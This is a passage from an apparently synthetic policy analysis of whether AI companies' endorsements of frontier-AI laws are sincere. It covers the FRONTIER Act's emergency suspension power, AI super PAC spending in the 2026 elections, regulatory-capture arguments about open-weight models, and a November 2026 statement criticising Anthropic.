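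The law could correct this by requiring Commerce to explain in writing whenever it does not seek an order after an evaluator reports an imminent risk. It could also let someone, perhaps a state attorney general, challenge that decision. Officials would then have to justify inaction as well as action, which would make the careful process Amodei described more likely.

The FRONTIER Act would also require officials to justify a suspension, so the alternative to a court is not an unlimited power. The main difference is whether the model stays in use while they do so.

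To illustrate what that difference could cost, suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster within 45 days, and suspending a safe model for that time costs $1 billion. The expected cost is $5 billion if the model stays in use and $900 million (0.9 × $1 billion) if it is suspended. At these costs, suspension is cheaper whenever the chance of disaster is above 1/51, or about 2%.

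A judge who required proof that a disaster was more likely than not would suspend a model only if the chance exceeded 50%. At any risk between 2% and 50%, the court would leave the model in use when it should have suspended it. The standard of proof therefore matters more than whether a court is involved. The draft's balancing instruction would make the problem worse because it mentioned the cost of suspending the model but not the $5 billion cost of leaving it in use.

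Anthropic's own framework suggested a better design, with temporary remedies that a court would later have to uphold. Officials could stop an urgent danger at once but would have to defend their decision within a fixed time. That would provide nearly all the discipline Amodei wanted. His argument is a good one for judicial review, but it does not justify making the government win in court before it can act.

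His reasoning also differed from the framework's. In June, Anthropic listed court enforcement as a safeguard against agency overreach, and Cimino likewise defended it as protection against abuse. The claim that courts would make regulation stricter came later and could still be true, but the earlier reason fits the draft better.

### The five measures and the promise of a floor

In late November Amodei published the second part of an essay on pacing frontier AI. In his December post, he promised that Anthropic would support the essay's five proposed measures, with federal preemption mainly setting minimum standards that states could exceed.

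| Measure | Is it in the FRONTIER Act? | What would show that Anthropic supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal risk assessments by developers | Yes | Very little, because Anthropic already publishes them |
| Compulsory testing and audits | Yes | Campaigning again for the Massachusetts provision if it expires |
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Partly, because verifiers can see staff, systems and records | Asking for a legal right of access that a developer cannot withdraw |
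| A waiting period that slows recursive self-improvement | No | Proposing a length and a trigger, then backing a bill that contains them |
| Slowing or stopping releases on safety grounds | Yes, in emergencies | Accepting a power that officials can use before a full court case |

The waiting period between generations of models is the most demanding of these. It would give the developer and regulators time to test each generation. If a developer could produce a new generation every four months, a compulsory two-month wait would reduce its output from three generations a year to two. The effect would depend heavily on what counted as a new generation, because if the definition were too narrow, a developer could make many small improvements without triggering the wait.

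Amodei's promise about preemption is even more useful for testing the forestalling hypothesis. In the earlier example with five states, a federal ceiling costing 60 lowered the developer's expected cost from 70.5 to 64. If the same law were a floor, it would raise the expected cost to 0.295 × 60 + 0.705 × 100, or 88.2, so a company trying to forestall regulation would have good reason to oppose it.

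If Anthropic acts on the promise, that will be stronger evidence against the forestalling hypothesis than any of its endorsements of transparency laws. For now it is a statement of intent, and the word "mainly" allows exceptions. These could be narrow, such as stopping two states from requiring the same incident report in different formats, or wide enough to again bar states from requiring outside evaluation.

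A revised text would settle much of this, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one. In October, Cimino said the company planned to update the preemption language. By December, Amodei was unsure whether the company would draft new legislation, and thought an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on might work better. That may be a sensible way to work with Congress, but the problem with the first draft was its wording, and an informal framework would give outsiders no wording to check.

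Amodei said Anthropic would judge state and federal bills by how well they matched the five measures, and then support them or propose amendments. The FRONTIER Act would be a good bill to start with if its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress. It contains most of the measures but also a permanent ceiling. Anthropic could ask the sponsors to replace that ceiling with a floor, add a waiting period and keep the Secretary's emergency power.

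Some members might then vote against the bill, as Cimino warned, and Anthropic would have to choose between a strong law with a ceiling and perhaps no federal law. Accepting narrow preemption would not prove that Anthropic had been forestalling, since a sincere company might make the same choice. Anthropic's case would be much weaker if it never asked for the floor, or if it asked in public while its lobbyists told congressional offices they could leave the floor out.

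## What endorsing cost the companies and what they stood to gain

An endorsement is better evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice that an insincere company would not make. Economists call such an endorsement a costly signal. Anthropic gave up very little when Amodei promised to support a federal floor.

Suppose that by endorsing a strict law, a company gains publicity worth 5, loses 4 in money and political trouble, and raises the law's chance of passing by five percentage points. A company trying to forestall the law, which would lose 100 if it passed, ends up 4 worse off by endorsing (5 − 4 − 0.05 × 100), so it stays silent. A company that wants the law, and values it at 40, ends up 3 better off (5 − 4 + 0.05 × 40), so it endorses. But if the publicity is worth 10, the company trying to forestall the law ends up 1 better off and endorses too. A company's spending on politics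 therefore proves little about whether it wants the law until we know what it got in return.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

Most of the industry's campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

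The fundraising totals below are the networks' own figures, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Meta's figure comes from The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*.

| Network | Money from AI companies, their leaders and investors | Network's total |
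| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Over $140 million by April 2026 |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic, which may not go to elections; $1 million from Dario Amodei | Over $80 million by June 2026, before half of Anthropic's money arrived |
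| Meta's four committees | $65 million from Meta, for state elections | $65 million |

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without sending an opponent of regulation to Congress.

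*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) treated the primary as a fight between the two companies. That slightly overstates their role, because Anthropic had given its money on condition that none of it went to elections, and Brockman had given his own money. But the race took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

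Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, White (2026) likewise found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won all the safe races, but that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races backed candidates who lost.

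The results were not a clear victory for regulation either. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) linked the Democrats' success partly to anger about data centres, which is a different issue from catastrophic risk.

The elections make future endorsements harder to interpret. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If a company trying to forestall regulation cannot keep supporters of regulation out of office, it has to rely more on concessions. A company that endorses a strict law in 2027 may just be responding to a greater threat of regulation.

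Meta aimed its spending at state politics, beginning in Texas and Illinois. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* shows that one of Meta's new committees, which supports Republicans, had raised $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million by the end of March. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on the Texas primaries. Meta has data centres in Texas, and legislators there expect to debate rules for them in 2027, so some of this money may have had nothing to do with frontier safety. In Illinois, Meta put money into at least four legislative races, but the House still passed SB 315 with no votes against.

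Meta's record most closely fits the simplest form of the forestalling hypothesis. The company signed the voluntary White House Accord, refused to sign any part of the EU Code, and paid to elect state politicians friendly to AI.

### Companies whose leaders or associations fought the same laws

OpenAI praised New York's amended RAISE Act in December 2025. Over the next six months, a network that OpenAI's president had helped fund spent more than $8 million to keep the law's author out of Congress.

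OpenAI has said that no outside political group speaks for it, and Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity. Both statements may be true, but his donations were not completely separate from the company's political work. Transformer reported that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws, had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". A company trying to forestall stricter laws would find this arrangement useful, because it could get credit for supporting a mild law while its president's donations discouraged legislators from passing a stricter one.

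Leading the Future had said that the couple would donate $50 million, but Brockman has since stopped giving. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI staff in June that the network had become a distraction and that the couple had no plans to give more. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt to block regulation, and in July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Brockman's decision makes OpenAI's position more consistent, but it is not a costly signal, because it saved him $25 million.

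Outsiders may not always be able to see such contradictions. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, reports that the network used newly formed companies in Delaware to move over $30 million. A watchdog group has accused it of breaking federal disclosure rules by doing so.

In Google's case, the opposition came from trade associations rather than its executives. Google signed the EU Code although CCIA had opposed compulsory outside assessments. It took no position of its own on SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute notes that TechNet, which represents Google, opposed the bill.

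Anthropic's political donations mostly match its endorsements. In February, Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the Public First network, which opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July and wrote that transparency alone was insufficient. The draft bill it circulated that autumn fits poorly with these donations, because it would have displaced state rules without matching the safeguards in Anthropic's own framework.

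The ban on using Anthropic's money in elections is also weaker than it looks, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can save its other donations for campaigns. A week after the first gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the network's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores. Amodei's own $1 million donation had no such restriction, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

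Anthropic could easily afford these gifts. In May it reported annualized revenue of more than $47 billion, so $40 million was less than eight hours' revenue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, give $1.5 trillion as the company's value at its November share offering. If the good publicity raised that value by 0.003%, the increase was larger than the gifts. The gifts are evidence of which policies Anthropic wanted to promote, but their size does not show that the company was sincere.

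### The sacrifices Amodei lists

In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei argued that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the past year far outweighed Calvin's complaints. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

| What Amodei lists | What outsiders can confirm | Another possible reason for it |
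| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | The endorsements | SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did |
| Delaying the Mythos model | Anthropic first gave it only to selected cyber defenders | A serious attack could have led to lawsuits and strict laws |
| Strong safeguards against biological misuse | That the model refuses some requests, but not how many sales Anthropic lost | The same fear of lawsuits and strict laws |
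| The dispute with the Pentagon | The court rulings | Support from customers and staff who dislike military uses |
| Supporting chip export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese companies | The company's stated policies | Export controls also slow Chinese competitors |

Amodei said that supporting SB 53 was politically perilous because AI regulation was very unpopular at the time. It was unpopular with the Trump administration and much of the industry, but two months before the endorsement, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's own February announcement cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

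The administration's hostility is easier to verify. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The next month, an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's own designation.

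Anthropic clearly suffered for its position, but that dispute was about military uses of its models, and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 were about foreign access. Officials may have treated the company more harshly because they disliked its support for regulation, but neither dispute began with a law it had endorsed.

Amodei's list also included a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the gift was worth about $75 billion at the offering price, nearly 2,000 times what Anthropic gave Public First Action. This is a very large sacrifice for shareholders, but it is little evidence of which laws Anthropic wants.

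Most of the list has the same problem. These choices are decent evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers of AI seriously, but a company can be careful with its own models and still resist outside control, perhaps because it trusts its own judgment more than the government's.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think that developers support regulation to raise their rivals' costs. Compliance often has a large fixed cost, which falls hardest on small firms. For example, a hypothetical law that required each company to spend $10 million a year on lawyers, auditors and reports would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns $47 billion and 10% from one that earns $100 million. The large company may gain if the law drives the small one out of the market.

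David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes a version of this charge about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported that he argues greater scrutiny of these models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

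Advocates of open models add that no single company can control who uses them. Businesses can use them to avoid depending on one supplier, and researchers can study and modify them more freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued against the broader theory that companies exaggerate the danger to get favourable rules. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also pointed to people who gave up money to raise the alarm, such as Jacob Coxon, who probably lost millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic in September 2026.

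Alexander's other main argument was that AI leaders had the same fears before they had companies to protect. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. At OpenAI in 2017, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's and Brockman's later political donations differ in much the same way.

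This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to get favourable laws. It is much weaker evidence about whether the laws favour his company, because someone who sincerely fears a technology can still prefer rules that suit his own business, perhaps without noticing the bias.

Anthropic addressed this narrower charge in February. It said the policies it supported were not for its own benefit, since they meant more scrutiny of companies like itself, and would not hold back smaller developers. Amodei argues that the developer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse once it has released the weights. That is true, and it is a good reason to treat such models differently even though closed developers would benefit.

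### Small firms and open-weight models under the laws

The endorsed state laws put little burden on small firms, because California, New York and Illinois all apply their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. In the two-firm model of competition used earlier for Xcel Energy, if a law adds 10 to one firm's cost per unit and exempts its competitor, the regulated firm's profit falls from about 1,111 to 711, while the exempt firm's rises to about 1,344. A developer that wanted to burden start-ups should therefore have opposed the exemption.

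The companies' conduct mostly goes against the charge that they endorsed these laws to burden smaller competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after legislators had raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more companies. The objection to exempting smaller companies came from opponents of the bill, including CCIA, a trade association that represents Google and Meta.

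The threshold does not remove the problem entirely. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay the same $10 million to comply as one eighty times its size, so growing past the limit could be expensive. Anthropic's federal framework would also cover companies with little revenue if they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A young competitor could meet that test, but a company spending that much is not small and may well be able to build a dangerous model.

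The charge is stronger for open-weight models. None of the three state laws forbids publishing model weights, but a release ban could have that effect without mentioning openness. Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer build equally capable models, each of which would give useful help in 5% of serious attempts to make a biological weapon. The closed developer's filters block that help in nine out of ten cases, which leaves 0.5%. The open-weight developer can add the same filters, but users can remove them, so an evaluator should assume the full 5%.

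A ban on unreasonable risks, like the one Anthropic supported in Illinois, might block only the open model. This would favour closed developers, but it would also reflect a real difference in danger. Legislators could limit the unfairness by requiring evaluators to compare the open model with what people can already do using existing tools, so that developers could still release weights that add little risk.

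Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a more suspicious case. OpenAI has warned against it, and in July Anthropic asked for policies to curb "distillation attacks". Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict even models built independently. Such restrictions would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors whether or not the competing models were dangerous. This gives some support to the charge that the companies want rules that burden rivals, but distillation policy is separate from the transparency and audit laws they endorsed.

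### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It also said the company had quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

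The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the center said that Anthropic had removed its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The center also complained that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

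More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

The charge that a law serves Anthropic's interests is less informative when it comes from critics who want opposite changes to that law. Verdon's allies might object that the law burdens Anthropic's competitors, while safety advocates might object that it requires too little of Anthropic.

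Anthropic's record partly supports the center's more specific claim about weakening bills. The Future of Life Institute records that in 2024 the company raised concerns about SB 1047 and helped shape the final version, before Amodei said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's draft federal bill and its reported objection to injunctions in the Senate talks are better examples. But Anthropic also supported the strictest bills in Illinois and Massachusetts, and Google and Meta opposed more of these laws, usually through their associations. The statement singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to hold it to a higher standard, but it does not make Anthropic's lobbying worse than Google's or Meta's.

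The charge about investors is also plausible. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the offering, and a safety reputation that added only 0.1% to its value would be worth $1.5 billion. Philip Morris had also expected support for regulation to help its share price. However, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. If safety advocates stop giving Anthropic credit for endorsing laws, its future endorsements will bring it less publicity and so be better evidence of sincerity.

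Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement directly. In October, Amodei had defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He had also argued that a responsible company can raise industry standards much more effectively from the frontier, which is his main answer to the charge of racing. He has not responded as directly to the charge that the regulation Anthropic supports is self-serving. His December promise to support a federal floor comes closest, because a floor would let states impose rules that Anthropic had not chosen.
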